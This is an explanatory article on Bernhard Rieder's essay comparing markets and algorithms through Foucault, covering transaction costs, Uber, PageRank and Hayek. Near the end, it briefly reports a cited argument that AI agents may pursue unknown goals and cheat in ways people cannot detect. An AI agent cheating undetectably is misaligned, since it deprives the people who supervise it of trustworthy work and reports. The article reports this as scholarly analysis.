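# Bernhard Rieder's "Beyond Surveillance: How Do Markets and Algorithms 'Think'?"

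## What is the essay, and how does it differ from other uses of Foucault on algorithms?

*Beyond Surveillance: How Do Markets and Algorithms "Think"?* (2017) is an essay by the media scholar Bernhard Rieder on what computing and economic thought have in common. It draws on the French philosopher Michel Foucault (1926–1984), especially his lectures on government and the market. Rieder worked in new media and digital culture at the University of Amsterdam and had already written about PageRank, the formula behind Google's search rankings, and the Bayes classifier, a statistical technique used for tasks such as filtering spam. The peer-reviewed, open-access journal *Le foucaldien* published the twenty-page essay on 1 September 2017.

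Rieder claims that market economies and computer networks share assumptions about knowledge and reinforce each other, and that the markets software supports are designed and can be changed. He argues this through three "probes", lines of inquiry that he says need much more work. In the first, which is economic, he argues that computers help to create markets by lowering transaction costs, the costs of finding a partner, agreeing terms and checking that people keep them. In the second, he takes up Foucault's description of the market as a "place of truth", where economists expect the true price to appear, and looks for a similar trust in procedure around algorithms. In the third, he borrows the philosopher Gilles Deleuze's idea of the "fini-unlimited", a finite number of components that yields practically unlimited combinations. He uses it to argue that the rules of a market or a ranking could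 have been different, which makes choosing them a matter of ethics and politics.

### Discipline, government and the market

People who study computing know Foucault best for *Discipline and Punish* (1975), his history of the prison. He uses "discipline" to mean a way of training people. The staff of a school, barracks or hospital watch those in their charge, record what they do, compare the record with a norm and correct whoever falls short. The emblem of this power is the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's plan for a prison whose inmates can never tell whether the guard in the central tower is looking. Patrick Gamez's *Inhuman Hermeneutics of the Self* (2023) stresses that the guard hardly needs to look, because the inmates know that he could and adjust their own conduct.

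In Foucault's account of discipline, written records matter as much as the Panopticon's tower. Tobias Matzner (2017), in *Opening Black Boxes is Not Enough*, returns to Foucault's passages on eighteenth-century hospitals, whose rules required an examination every day, including holidays, and on the École Militaire, which reclassified its pupils at short intervals. Each pupil became a "case", and the school used the pupil's file to guide the next lesson or punishment.

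In two later lecture courses, *Security, Territory, Population* and *The Birth of Biopolitics*, Foucault asked how authorities steer people whom they neither lock up nor drill. He used the word "governmentality" for the ways of reasoning and the techniques with which authorities guide conduct, often indirectly. The usual short definition, "conduct of conducts", goes back to a lecture of February 1978, according to *Algorithmic Governmentality, Digital Sovereignty, and Agency Affordances*. In their French article *Gouvernementalité algorithmique et perspectives d'émancipation* (2013), Antoinette Rouvroy and Thomas Berns quote a passage from the same course in which Foucault explains that law forbids and discipline prescribes, while what he calls security changes the circumstances until the unwanted thing becomes rarer or milder. To take an example that isn't Foucault's, a law can ban speeding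 in a village, an instructor can train learners not to speed, and a planner can narrow the road until few drivers feel like going fast. Governmentality includes all three approaches, of which the planner's is the newest.

For Foucault, neoliberalism is a branch of this indirect government and has little to do with wanting a weak state. Classical liberals thought that markets flourish when rulers leave them alone. The neoliberals he studied, first the German Ordoliberals and then the economists of the Chicago school, held that competitive markets do not arise by themselves and that governments must keep working to sustain them, or, in the phrase Rieder translates, "govern for the market rather than because of the market". The citizen who suits such a regime is an "entrepreneur of himself" who continually invests in his own human capital. Stephen Shapiro (2019) points out in *Foucault, Neoliberalism,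 Algorithmic Governmentality, and the Loss of Liberal Culture* that Foucault knew the objection that this was only liberalism under a new label. Rieder's essay relies on the difference between classical liberalism and neoliberalism, because if markets need constant upkeep, software can do some of it.

Rieder adds a term from outside Foucault, "technicity", which he takes from Gilbert Simondon's 1958 book on technical objects. It means the properties and logic that a technical object has of its own, beyond the aims of its users. On this view, knowing who owns a ranking algorithm and what they want from it is not enough, because two firms with the same desire for advertising money could use formulas that rank different pages first. Rieder therefore declines to treat computers as "agents" of neoliberalism, or as mere tools of people and ideologies. David Beer (2017), in *The Social Power of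 Algorithms*, credits Rieder's article on the Bayes classifier with opening a "middle ground" between grand theories of algorithms and their technical details. Beer also gives a reason to be careful with technicity. Designers model algorithms on visions of the social world and adjust them when the results disappoint, so anyone who studies the formula apart from its setting will probably misjudge its power.

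The title uses "think" figuratively. Rieder thinks Foucault's greatest lesson was to ask how discourses (organised bodies of talk and practice) "think", meaning what the people working within them hold to be true about the world and accept as evidence and argument. The title extends this question from discourses to mechanisms such as markets and algorithms, but the essay does not fully explain the step. One workable reading is that mechanisms have assumptions built into them. For example, a search engine that counts links as votes treats attention from other page-makers as authority, whatever its engineers believe.

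### Had scholars neglected the later lectures?

Rieder begins by complaining that scholars of big data have concentrated on Foucault's work on surveillance, because it is more obviously applicable, and have done much less with governmentality. In support he quotes the sociologist Nicholas Gane, who wrote in *The governmentalities of neoliberalism* (2012) that "the governmentalities of such technologies remain under-theorized". The quotation is an awkward fit for a move beyond surveillance, because Gane's subject there is how liberalism and neoliberalism operate through different *models* of surveillance. Gane rereads *Discipline and Punish* in the light of Foucault's later lectures, without discarding either.

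By 2017 the complaint was also somewhat late. Rieder exempts Louise Amoore and John Cheney-Lippold, whose articles appeared in the same 2011 issue of *Theory, Culture & Society*. Matzner, writing a month before Rieder, counts a short text by Deleuze among the prime resources of surveillance studies, so even that field had moved some way from the panopticon. Rouvroy and Berns had already joined governmentality to algorithms in the title of an article available in English, *Algorithmic Governmentality and Prospects of Emancipation* (2013), which the essay does not cite. Rieder's remaining contribution was narrower than the complaint suggests. He compared the algorithm with the market, the centre of Foucault's 1979 lectures, and asked how far the two are alike.

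### Four accounts of algorithmic power

The accounts that descend from Foucault differ over what power takes hold of, how it does so, and where someone who objects might begin.

| Account | What power takes hold of | Means | Where an objection could begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panoptic surveillance | The individual's conduct | Visibility, files, examinations, norms | The norm, the record, the institution |
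| Societies of control | Fragments of data about people | Tracking, incentives, inferred categories | Hard to say, since no one claims to describe a whole person |
| Algorithmic governmentality | Relations between data, and people's surroundings | Profiling and pre-emption | The gap between profile and person; shared public life |
| Market comparison | Transactions, and the order in which people and things appear | Matching, pricing, ranking | The rules of the mechanism |

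Panoptic power targets a whole person who knows about it. That is oppressive, but it gives opponents something specific to challenge, such as a stated norm, a file that may be wrong, or a named warden. Deleuze thought this form of power was on its way out. Matzner identifies three changes in Deleuze's short 1990 essay, "Postscript on the Societies of Control". First, control needs no walls, since people can be tracked anywhere. Second, it steers people with incentives, through constant competition and perpetual training, rather than making them all fit one model. Third, the individual breaks up into a "dividual", a collection of samples that institutions can move and recombine without claiming to understand the person's life.

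Amoore applies the last idea to border security with her concept of the "data derivative", modelled on financial products whose value is detached from any underlying asset. Officials act on a risk that software infers from fragments of data. Cheney-Lippold looked at marketing, where companies infer a user's gender and other categories of identity from browsing habits. In both cases, a complaint would have to take a different form. A traveller can protest that her file misdescribes her, but that protest doesn't work against a score that nobody offered as a description. Deleuze himself suggested little in response beyond a search for new weapons.

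Rouvroy and Berns go furthest with their concept of algorithmic governmentality, a rationality that rests on automatically collecting, aggregating and analysing large amounts of data in order to model, anticipate and affect possible behaviour in advance. They break the process into three stages. First, institutions store traces that people have left behind more than handed over. Software then looks for correlations in them without a prior hypothesis. Finally, profiles built from these correlations guide action, which is directed less and less at the person and more at her surroundings.

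Their example is a flight from Brussels to Pisa, leaving in three days. A traveller sees a fare of €180 on a website, looks elsewhere, and finds nothing better. When she comes back half an hour later, the fare is €230, because the site has profiled her as a captive customer. From another computer with a different IP address, she would still see €180. The example is anecdotal, but it makes the argument vivid. The seller counts on alarm to make her buy by reflex, before she has formed a wish of her own.

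The airline is dealing here with her "statistical double", with which she has no relationship. Rouvroy and Berns conclude that this kind of government works on relations: the data are relations, the knowledge mined from them consists of relations between relations, and the measures that follow act on those. No one asks the woman herself to give an account of who she is. Errors do not help her, because the system absorbs each one as new data, and in screening for fraud or terrorism nobody treats a false alarm as a failure. The law did not cover such profiling either, because the European data protection directive of the time restricted decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data, and profiling can run on anonymous data. Rouvroy and Berns do leave a narrow way out. They call for knowledge, including technical knowledge, of the gap between statistical portraits and living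 people, and they want to rescue "the common", the space in which people who differ have to address one another.

Rieder never compared his argument with this one, but their pricing examples show the difference. His running example is Uber's surge pricing, which raises fares when ride requests exceed available drivers. The Pisa fare singles out one customer and works by cutting her reflection short, whereas surge pricing responds to demand across an area, and Uber publicly defends it with a textbook account of supply and demand. Even if that defence is poor, people can argue about a rule that has a public justification. In Rieder's account, power lies in the mechanisms that match, price and rank, so their design is where to contest it. He observes, for example, that Facebook chose to build a news feed that maximises advertising revenue and had no technical need to do so.

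Rouvroy has since taken a harder line. In the Green European Journal interview *Algorithmic Governmentality and the Death of Politics*, she calls optimisation the exact opposite of politics, because politics means going beyond the current state of affairs and optimisation only keeps that state favourable to certain stakeholders. Her view is still closer to Rieder's than it sounds. She traces the systems' goals to industrial interests, and in 2013 Rouvroy and Berns had already granted that even self-learning machines carry their designers' views of the world. All three therefore think that people set these goals, but Rieder and Rouvroy disagree about whether setting better ones would be enough. Rieder considers that choice political in itself, whereas Rouvroy thinks that optimising for a kinder goal would still not be politics.

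Rouvroy and Berns also saw the link to liberalism. They argue that algorithmic government deepens the liberal ideal of rulers who seem to have no project of ruling and merely follow reality. Rouvroy later devoted an article, *La gouvernementalité algorithmique* (2016), to the question of what is completely new in algorithmic government compared with capitalism and neoliberalism. Rieder's comparison partly answers that question by showing that the wish to hand judgement over to an impersonal procedure is not new, since economists had long wanted prices to play that role.

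### The case for keeping surveillance central

Speaking a few months after Edward Snowden exposed the scale of state monitoring, Christian Laval (2014) called surveillance quite central to the political struggles of the day in *Foucault, la surveillance et nous*. Five years later, Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* used the word to name an economic system. In Gamez's summary, companies gather a "behavioural surplus", the traces people leave when sensors or programs can record what they do, and use it to predict and then produce behaviour. Zuboff also writes of the "uncontract", an arrangement in which automatic enforcement replaces trust between the parties. Gamez gives Jathan Sadowski's related example of a car that stops working in traffic because its owner is late with a payment.

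The example bears directly on Rieder's first probe. One cost that computers lower is the cost of checking whether people keep to their terms, and they lower it by monitoring people. Rieder himself notes that Uber's apps constantly monitor their users and that drivers with low ratings can lose their accounts. He suggests that markets and disciplines intersect here. He therefore still includes surveillance, but as a working part of the market, where others would make it the main explanation. A reader could fairly ask whether the market would run without it.

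Gamez shares most of Zuboff's worries but doubts that surveillance is central to them. He argues that panopticism worked because people who might be seen held themselves back, whereas users now disclose intimate and sometimes compromising things online with little sign of concern. He offers this as an anecdotal impression, and it counts only against the panoptic version of the thesis, because Zuboff's mechanism does not require people to hold back and works better when they don't.

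Matzner raises a more troublesome objection. He argues that repeated measurement and response form people, both in a school that examines its pupils daily and through a phone that can take readings several times a second, though the phone does this in scattered moments instead of in one place. He therefore disagrees with those who want to open the "black box" of an algorithm and check it. They assume that people are already formed and can be compared with their data, when the algorithm and the data help to form them. The same objection applies to Rieder, who wants to know what a fair algorithm would look like in a specific context. Drivers who have spent years tending their ratings are not neutral judges of whether a rating system is fair. Rieder mentions the entrepreneur of himself but does not pursue what happens to people who live that way.

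Rieder's approach addresses questions that critiques of surveillance tend to overlook, such as what a news feed should put first. Privacy rules could halve the data Facebook holds without answering that question. But he treats ownership and profit only briefly. He gives the social damage of spreading markets, "generalized precarity and permanent pressure to perform", a single sentence, and he says little about who could change the rules.

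### A later Foucauldian view, and the essay's reception

By 2023, Gamez was arguing that digital capitalism continues what Foucault called biopolitics, the government of the life and welfare of populations. He disagrees with Colin Koopman, who in 2019 proposed "infopower" as a new kind of power and traced it through American birth registration, personality testing and the racial data of the property trade. Gamez admires Koopman's history but doesn't accept that infopower is a new kind of power. He jokes that if every new technique had its own form of power, email would give us "mailpower". He sees the continuity in how companies handle risk, since insurers were turning individuals into numbers long before the computer and companies that score customers today continue the practice.

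Gamez then comes very close to Rieder's second probe. Neoliberals trusted the market to process information that no ruler could possess, but once people see the market as an information processor, a better one can replace it. Rieder compares markets and algorithms, whereas Gamez argues that algorithms take over the market's authority. His outlook is also much darker than Rieder's and closer to that of Rouvroy and Berns. A system that needs people only to keep behaving, and so to keep leaving traces, gives them no inner truth to defend, and he struggles to say what transgression against it would mean.

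The less people can interpret the patterns a machine learning system acts on, the less of a rule there is to redesign. Rieder offers the start of a reply. He insists that people always read data with some interest in view, and even a model that nobody can interpret has a target and a set of examples that somebody chose. But he wrote with spam filters and news feeds in mind, and the reply needs more development than he gives it.

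Gamez does not mention Rieder, though their arguments are close. This is fairly typical of the essay's reception. Other writers have cited it more than they have debated it, and an extended published reply to its three probes is hard to find. The online magazine Berfrois reposted the text, and in July 2022 an investment blog reprinted the abstract, noting that *Le foucaldien* had relaunched that year as *Genealogy+Critique*.

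## How do computers help to create markets?

The neoliberals Foucault discusses held that competitive markets need constant upkeep, which raises the question of who should do it. The Ordoliberals had governments in mind. Rieder thinks computers provide one way to produce markets, though not the only one. He bases his argument on an economist's article from 1937, a conference paper on information systems from 1985 and an essay on privacy from 1994.

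### Why anyone bothers with a firm

The economist Ronald Coase noticed that price theory did not describe what happens inside a company. In the theory, workers move to wherever their labour fetches the highest price, but Coase (1937) points out in *The Nature of the Firm* that a workman changes departments because he is ordered to. Firms were full of planning, even though the economy around them was supposed to run itself. This raises the question of why anyone would build a hierarchy if prices can coordinate production.

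Coase answers that using prices costs something. A buyer has to discover the relevant prices, then negotiate and conclude a separate contract for each exchange. A long contract saves some of this negotiation, but the buyer can't foresee exactly what she will want done in a year. Employment avoids this problem because the worker agrees, in return for pay, to follow directions within certain limits, and the employer decides the details later. A firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as buying on the market or leaving the job to another firm. It reaches that point because managers find each additional transaction harder to organise and make more mistakes about where to put people and materials.

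Claudio Ciborra applied this reasoning to information systems in *Reframing the Role of Computers in Organizations* (1985). Designers at the time saw the computer as a store of data or as an aid to a manager's decisions. Ciborra objected that both views assume an organisation whose members all want the same thing, whereas in practice people slant the information they pass on and their colleagues have to work out what to believe. He treated organisations as networks of contracts between people whose goals only partly overlap. A computer is then a "mediating technology", like the telephone or money, which can lower the costs of searching for partners, drawing up contracts and controlling what the parties do afterwards. Ciborra concluded that information technology is a means of "creating/expanding markets", citing airline reservations and electronic funds transfer.

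Ciborra's list differs slightly from Coase's. Coase thought long contracts were difficult because nobody can specify the future. Ciborra, following the economist Oliver Williamson, also worried about people taking advantage of one another. The usual remedy is to watch them, which is how monitoring enters the economics of markets.

Before software can do any of this, someone has to put the activity into a form a computer can handle. In *Surveillance and capture* (1994), the computer scientist Philip Agre contrasts two ways of thinking about privacy. The surveillance model relies on visual metaphors such as Big Brother and comes from experience of secret police. The capture model relies on metaphors of language. System designers divide an activity into units and name them, and people then have to work in those units so that the computer can track their activity in real time. In a later essay,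 Agre (2001) presented the capture model as a reconstruction of what systems analysts had traditionally done.

Rieder quotes Agre's argument that capture standardises activities and so prepares them for "an eventual transition to market-based relationships". Strangers can trade a standard unit without first agreeing on what it consists of. Agre connected this process with the growth of temporary employment and outsourcing. But standardisation need not lead to a market, since it also makes a task easier for a manager to supervise.

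### One ride, step by step

Rieder's main example is Uber. Suppose a passenger wants to cross London. When she opens the app, it uses GPS and a detailed map to turn her street corner into a location that software can process, which is an example of capture. The system then offers the trip to a nearby driver. The *search* cost falls for both, because she does not have to telephone minicab offices and he does not have to drive around looking for a fare.

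Uber lowers the *contracting* cost because the driver and passenger do not have to negotiate. Each accepted Uber's terms of service on joining, and the app calculates the fare, adding a surcharge when demand is high.

When the car arrives, the app takes the payment. In the London cases that later went to court, Uber kept 20 per cent and passed the rest to the driver. The driver does not have to worry about a passenger running off without paying, which also removes part of the cost of *enforcing* the bargain. Finally, the app prompts the passenger to rate the driver from 1 to 5. She will probably never meet him again and could hardly check his record herself, but earlier passengers' ratings give her some of that information. The ratings, together with the apps' constant monitoring, lower the *control* cost.

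### From rides to posts

Rieder finds the same blueprint in other successful online companies. Each makes units of some kind available: consumer goods on Amazon, films and series on Netflix, housing on Airbnb, people on Facebook. These marketplaces hold far more units than a physical one could, so they need data collection and filtering to function.

Rieder calls Facebook a marketplace by drawing on Foucault's observation that neoliberals regard competition, more than exchange, as the essential feature of a market. Posts do compete for attention, but defining markets by competition weakens the link with Coase, whose transaction costs arise when people make a deal. Someone who scrolls past a friend's holiday photographs has no price to discover and no contract to enforce. The transaction-cost argument fits Uber, Airbnb and Amazon well, but it fits Facebook mainly where it sells advertising.

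Rieder's argument about competition is broader. He thinks counters and rankings, which constantly show people where they stand, push each person to become Foucault's "entrepreneur of himself". For example, Uber publishes tips on how drivers can keep their ratings high. Rieder adds that the company could use ratings in its matching software to give poorly rated drivers fewer pickups, but he doesn't show that it did. He sees discipline entering the market at this point.

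In *Algorithmic Management in the Platform Economy* (2021), the sociologists David Stark and Ivana Pais argue that platforms monitor people extensively, but often not to discipline them. A driver, for example, has no supervisor. Passengers rate him for their own reasons, software turns their ratings into a score, and the company acts on it. At each step, someone can deny responsibility for the result.

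Rieder's reading is more convincing for Uber's drivers. The company sets a required average rating, warns drivers who fall below it and eventually removes those who do not improve. This closely resembles the school or barracks in Foucault's history, except that customers do the watching. Rankings differ because, as Stark and Pais explain, they measure people against each other, whereas ratings measure them against a standard. An Airbnb host can do everything right and still fall in the rankings because other hosts did better, and however much she improves, there is no standard she can meet to pass.

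### Does cheaper coordination favour markets?

Coase expected the telephone and the telegraph to enlarge firms, because they made distant operations easier to manage. But he added in a footnote that most inventions change both the cost of organising and the cost of using prices. If the telephone lowered the cost of using prices more than the cost of organising, firms would shrink.

Suppose, using invented figures, that coordinating one ride costs 12 inside a firm and 15 on a market.

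| Situation | Cost in a firm | Cost on a market | Cheaper form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 12 | 15 | Firm |
| Software helps only the market | 12 | 6 | Market |
| Software helps both | 5 | 6 | Firm |

When the software helps both, it saves 9 on the market and only 7 in the firm, but the firm is still cheaper because it was 3 cheaper to begin with. The ride moves to the market only if the software saves over 3 more there than in the firm. Coase didn't need to allow for such a gap in his footnote because he was thinking of the transaction at the edge of the firm, for which the two costs start out equal.

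So falling coordination costs do not by themselves make markets spread, and Ciborra's own examples show computers supporting both markets and hierarchies. He wrote that a database shared by every department could in theory make a company's hierarchy superfluous, because the departments could trade with one another, but surveys found departments guarding their data. The knitwear company Benetton used its network both to connect shop tills with headquarters in Treviso, which helped headquarters to plan, and to support its market-like dealings with subcontractors. Ciborra believed that market transactions were the main field for data processing in 1985, but he called this a conviction and suggested that somebody take a census.

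### Is Uber a market?

Rieder writes that Uber can organise transport "through a market rather than a firm", though he limits the claim to the driving. That limit is sensible, since the people who run the platform work in a company with managers, but the best evidence against this claim is about the driving.

Two drivers, Mr Aslam and Mr Farrar, brought a test case over their employment status. Uber argued that it was only a technology provider and booking agent, and that drivers made their own contracts with passengers. In *Uber BV and others (Appellants) v Aslam and others (Respondents)* (2021), the UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument and held that the drivers were "workers", with rights to the minimum wage and paid leave. It found that Uber London contracts with passengers and engages drivers to carry out the bookings. Uber dictates the drivers' terms and sets the fare,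 and drivers may not charge more. If they decline or cancel too many requests, the app logs them off for ten minutes. Uber also restricts their contact with passengers, so they can't build up a clientele.

An independent trader would normally do most of these things himself. The court concluded that drivers had little or no ability to improve their position through "professional or entrepreneurial skill" and could in practice earn more only by working longer hours. This finding is a difficulty for Foucault's idea of the "entrepreneur of himself", but it doesn't refute it. Foucault was describing how a regime expects people to behave, and a company can ask its drivers to behave like entrepreneurs while giving them very little scope to do so.

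The ruling does not prove that Uber is a firm in Coase's sense, because British law counts some self-employed people as workers and the judges were asking whom employment legislation is meant to protect. Coase's test was whether one party directs the other's work. He found the same test in the law of master and servant, which lets a master tell a servant when to work, what to do and how to do it. Uber lets drivers choose their hours but controls much of the rest. Its standing terms also resemble the single contract that, for Coase, replaces a long series of bargains when someone joins a firm. A defender of Rieder could reply that commodity exchanges also impose standard contracts, and nobody thinks they employ the traders. But Uber, unlike an exchange, does not let buyers and sellers set the price.

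Stark and Pais avoid the choice by calling the platform a separate form of organisation. In their scheme, markets contract, hierarchies command, networks collaborate and platforms co-opt. Co-opting means using assets the platform company does not own and people it does not employ, such as the driver's car and the passenger's judgement of his driving. They also describe platform operators as private regulators who can change the terms whenever they like, which keeps everyone who depends on them uncertain. This description fills a gap in Rieder's argument, which moves with little explanation from governments that maintain markets to companies that do.

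Stark and Vanden Broeck's *Principles of Algorithmic Management* extends the idea beyond work. A shopper's click on a social media platform can buy a product, trigger an order for a component further up the supply chain and inform advertisers, although she works for none of these companies. Sociologists have not settled on one description. Vertesi and Enriquez's *The Ghost of Middle Management* (2025) describes gig platforms as a "heterarchical" form, which combines industrial control with features of post-bureaucratic organisation.

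"Co-opt" describes Uber better than "market" does, but it doesn't explain why a company would choose to work this way. Coase's transaction costs help explain that choice. Software makes it cheap to find drivers who supply their own cars and choose their own hours, and to direct them once they have accepted a trip. Rieder's first probe explains how Uber finds drivers much better than it explains how Uber directs them.

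### When software does the bargaining

In 2017 Rieder wrote about apps that match people and process their payments. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), consider AI agents, programs that can search, negotiate and buy on someone's behalf. Coase and his successors counted learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring compliance as costs, and Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to do these tasks very cheaply. An agent could open talks in January 2026 about a rental for the summer of 2027 and keep many such negotiations going at once. Shahidi and colleagues predict significant shifts in what companies make themselves and what they buy.

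They also expect new frictions. If an agent can write a tailored cover letter for almost nothing, applicants will send many more of them, and employers will find it harder to pick the right person. The effort of applying was partly useful, because employers could learn something about applicants from it. Shahidi and colleagues think platforms may have to restore some transaction costs, for instance by charging people to post. Rieder's probe does not allow for transaction costs that improve a market.

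If agents make buyers better at shopping, sellers may respond by making prices harder to compare. Many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences, and it largely failed to, which is a reason for caution here. Much would also depend on who supplies the agent, since one provided by the marketplace may steer the buyer towards what suits the marketplace. (Andrey Fradkin, one of the five authors, worked for Amazon when the chapter appeared.) All this is economic reasoning about what agents might do, and Shahidi and colleagues leave the net effect on welfare as an empirical question.

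In *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh give reasons to think that the firm's costs could fall just as steeply. People can pass on only so much of what they know, and most dislike work, so a growing company spends more and more on communication and supervision. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers could in principle design them not to shirk. Hadfield and Koh cite a model in which companies can merge or split as the cost of keeping different capabilities in one firm changes. When that cost falls and separate industries start to need similar capabilities, the economy switches suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries.

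They do not claim that this must happen, or that large firms would necessarily harm consumers. Their chapter also gives a reason to doubt that it will happen, since developers cannot be sure what goals an AI agent is actually pursuing, and agents may find ways to cheat that people can't detect. A company that has to check on its agents would again be paying for supervision.

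## In what sense do markets and algorithms produce truth?

Rieder's first probe treats a market as a way of coordinating people, and his second treats it as a way of finding something out. Economists take the price that traders settle on for wheat as information, and Rieder suspects people treat a search ranking or a surge fare in much the same way. He starts from Foucault's history of how a price came to count as a truth.

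### How the market became a place of truth

In *The Order of Things* (1966), Foucault divided European thought into periods, each with its own "épistémè", the assumptions that determine what counts as knowledge. In the classical épistémè, scholars sorted things into tables by their similarities and differences. A naturalist who found a new plant looked for its place in a scheme that already had room for every possible plant. Rieder explains that students of wealth worked similarly, judging an item's value by comparing it with other items.

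Around the end of the eighteenth century, a modern épistémè replaced this one, and scholars began to explain things by forces that unfold over time. Adam Smith and David Ricardo held that the "true" basis of an item's value was the hours of work needed to make it. Ricardo went further than Smith and would have based the price of a coat on the tailor's hours and also on the work that went into the wool, the tools and the organisation of the trade. Production now had its own regularities and history, which could not be set out in a table beforehand.

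In his 1978 lectures, Foucault tells a parallel story about population. Rulers had long thought of governing a nation as something like running a family. Then the physiocrats, French economists such as Quesnay and Turgot, noticed that a population has its own dynamics, seen in epidemics and in the self-reinforcing spirals of an economy. The new discipline of statistics let them describe these dynamics.

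The market became a "place of truth" once economists saw production and population as natural forces. These forces met in the market, so a ruler who interfered with it would keep supply and demand from producing the right price. The link between Foucault's lectures on the market and his earlier work on the épistémè is Rieder's own, since the lectures no longer use that word.

If value comes from labour, one can at least ask whether a price matches the work behind it. The marginalist economists of the late nineteenth century instead explained prices by how much buyers want one more unit of a good. In the most radical versions of their theory, Rieder writes, it no longer matters what value ultimately rests on. The right price is whatever the market sets. The meaning of "true" has changed from matching something to having come about in the right way. This leaves a gap in the history, because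 Rieder's comparison with algorithms depends on the later meaning, and he admits that Foucault's remarks on marginalism are tentative.

### The claim about markets and algorithms

Rieder sees a market as both an arena in which people deal with one another and a "calculative device", a term he takes from Michel Callon and Fabian Muniesa. It is a calculative device because these dealings produce a price, which people then use to decide what to make, buy or invest in.

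Rieder finds the same combination in search rankings, recommendation engines, automated auctions, machine learning and computer simulations. He argues that markets and many algorithms turn many separate signals into one result, such as a price, a ranking or a classification, and that the people who defend the procedure tell a "naturalizing narrative" in which it merely brings out what was already there. He thinks these narratives are often either vague or assumed as axioms.

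Markets and algorithms also give an answer whatever the reasons behind the signals they receive. One buyer may want tin for cans and another may be speculating, but the market arrives at a price without anyone having to decide what tin is really worth. Rieder calls this the "logistical" dimension of truth, which emphasizes producing a result much more than whether the result corresponds to anything.

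Rieder notes that this holds for markets only while people trade. If a house attracts no offers, it has no price, and the seller learns something from that. A ranking formula doesn't fail in this way, because it will put any set of pages in order, including pages that nobody has ever found useful.

### PageRank on three pages

The algorithm Rieder knows best is PageRank. In *What is in PageRank?*, Rieder (2012) explains that the formula counts a link as a vote and gives more weight to votes from important pages. This is circular, because each page's importance depends on the importance of the others. A computer solves this by giving every page an equal score and repeating the calculation until the scores settle.

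Suppose the web consists of three pages. A links to B and C, B links only to C, and C links only to A. Each page splits its score equally among the pages it links to. A receives all of C's score, B receives half of A's, and C receives the other half of A's plus all of B's. If the scores must add up to 1, the only solution is 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.4 for C. A ties with C, even though A has one incoming link and C has two, because A receives C's entire score.

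Google's founders added a damping factor, usually given as 0.85. They pictured a surfer who follows a link 85 per cent of the time and otherwise jumps to a page at random. With three pages, each now gets 0.15 ÷ 3 = 0.05 from the random jumps, and the links pass on only 85 per cent of what they did before:

A = 0.05 + 0.85 × C

B = 0.05 + 0.85 × (A ÷ 2)

C = 0.05 + 0.85 × (A ÷ 2 + B)

| Damping factor | A | B | C |
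|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no damping) | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| 0.85 | 0.388 | 0.215 | 0.397 |
| 0.5 | 0.359 | 0.256 | 0.385 |

C now comes first, although the links are unchanged and only the choice of a number broke the tie. At 0.5, C's lead over A grows and B catches up considerably, because a link from a powerful page is worth less than before. Rieder saw larger effects when he ran the formula on a randomly generated network. As he lowered the factor, a page with a single, very valuable link slipped down the ranking and a page with six links rose to the top. He concludes that whoever sets the factor commits to a theory of power, since a high value favours pages with powerful connections and lowering it brings the ranking closer to a simple count of links.

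The damping factor usually comes with two justifications. The technical one is that, without it, a closed loop of pages that link only to each other would accumulate more score with every round. The other is the random surfer, a good example of a vague naturalizing narrative. Rieder objects that the surfer explains how easily people might reach a page, but not why being easy to reach should make a page important.

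The ranking also depends on what he calls the "innocence of the link". Google can defend it as a measure of authority only if people link to pages because they think well of them. Once a high rank brings in money, some people build link farms, networks of pages that exist to pass score along. The comparison with markets is weaker here. Motives don't enter into either PageRank's formula or a market price, but a paid link discredits a ranking in a way that a speculator's bid doesn't discredit a price. Anyone defending PageRank therefore has to consider why people link, whereas a defense of prices mostly doesn't depend on why people buy.

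Rieder's evidence that the two fields influenced each other is mixed, because PageRank's background includes at least as much social psychology as economics. In 1976 Gabriel Pinski and Francis Narin devised a measure of scientific journals that weighted each citation by the citing journal's standing and divided by the number of citations that journal gave. With damping added, this measure is essentially PageRank. Rieder suspects that they drew on the economist Wassily Leontief's input-output models, though they do not cite him. Leo Katz's 1953 status index, another precursor of PageRank, grew out of questionnaires asking people whom they liked or admired.

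The same links can produce different rankings. Jon Kleinberg's HITS, which appeared at nearly the same time as PageRank, collects the pages that match a query and then calculates which of them have authority. A page can therefore rank high on one subject and low on another, whereas PageRank gives it a single score for the whole web. HITS has to repeat the calculation for every search, which makes it slower and more expensive to run. A search engine may therefore adopt PageRank's notion of authority because it is cheaper, before anyone has asked which notion is better.

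### Hayek's case for prices

Rieder turns to the economist Friedrich Hayek for a fuller account of why anyone should trust a price. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that the problem of a rational economy is how to use knowledge that nobody has in full. Much of this knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place. A shipper makes his living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows about opportunities that will be gone next week. A planning board could not collect such knowledge as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter.

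Decisions should therefore rest with what Hayek calls the "man on the spot", who can learn what he needs to know about the rest of the economy from prices. Suppose that tin becomes scarce, perhaps because a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. Hayek thinks it significant that the cause doesn't matter. The price rises, and people who use tin economise. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise too, and the adjustment spreads through the economy although hardly anyone knows what started it. Hayek describes prices as "a system of telecommunications" and says that this is more than a metaphor, though he concedes that the adjustments are probably never perfect.

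The comparison between markets and machines is partly Hayek's own. According to *The Use of Surveillance in Market Society*, a paper from the Mercatus Center, he also likened democracy, the rule of law and money to machines or devices.

Rieder takes a more general lesson from Hayek, arguing that neoliberal economics and the move to automated decisions both reflect a deep distrust of people's ability, as individuals or as institutions, to decide well and fairly. Companies present algorithms as a remedy that can weigh far more signals than a person can and has no interests of its own.

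This is only partly right about Hayek. He distrusted anyone who claimed to survey the whole economy, but he trusted the shipper and the estate agent, and he saw nothing wrong with their profiting from what they knew. The market he describes uses their judgement, while a company that automates a decision often takes that decision away from the person on the spot. Distrust of individual judgement also didn't begin with markets. Rieder's PageRank article quotes the historian Theodore Porter on bureaucracies, which adopted numbers and fixed rules to screen out the biases of individual officials. The faith in procedure that Rieder describes owes something to bureaucracies as well.

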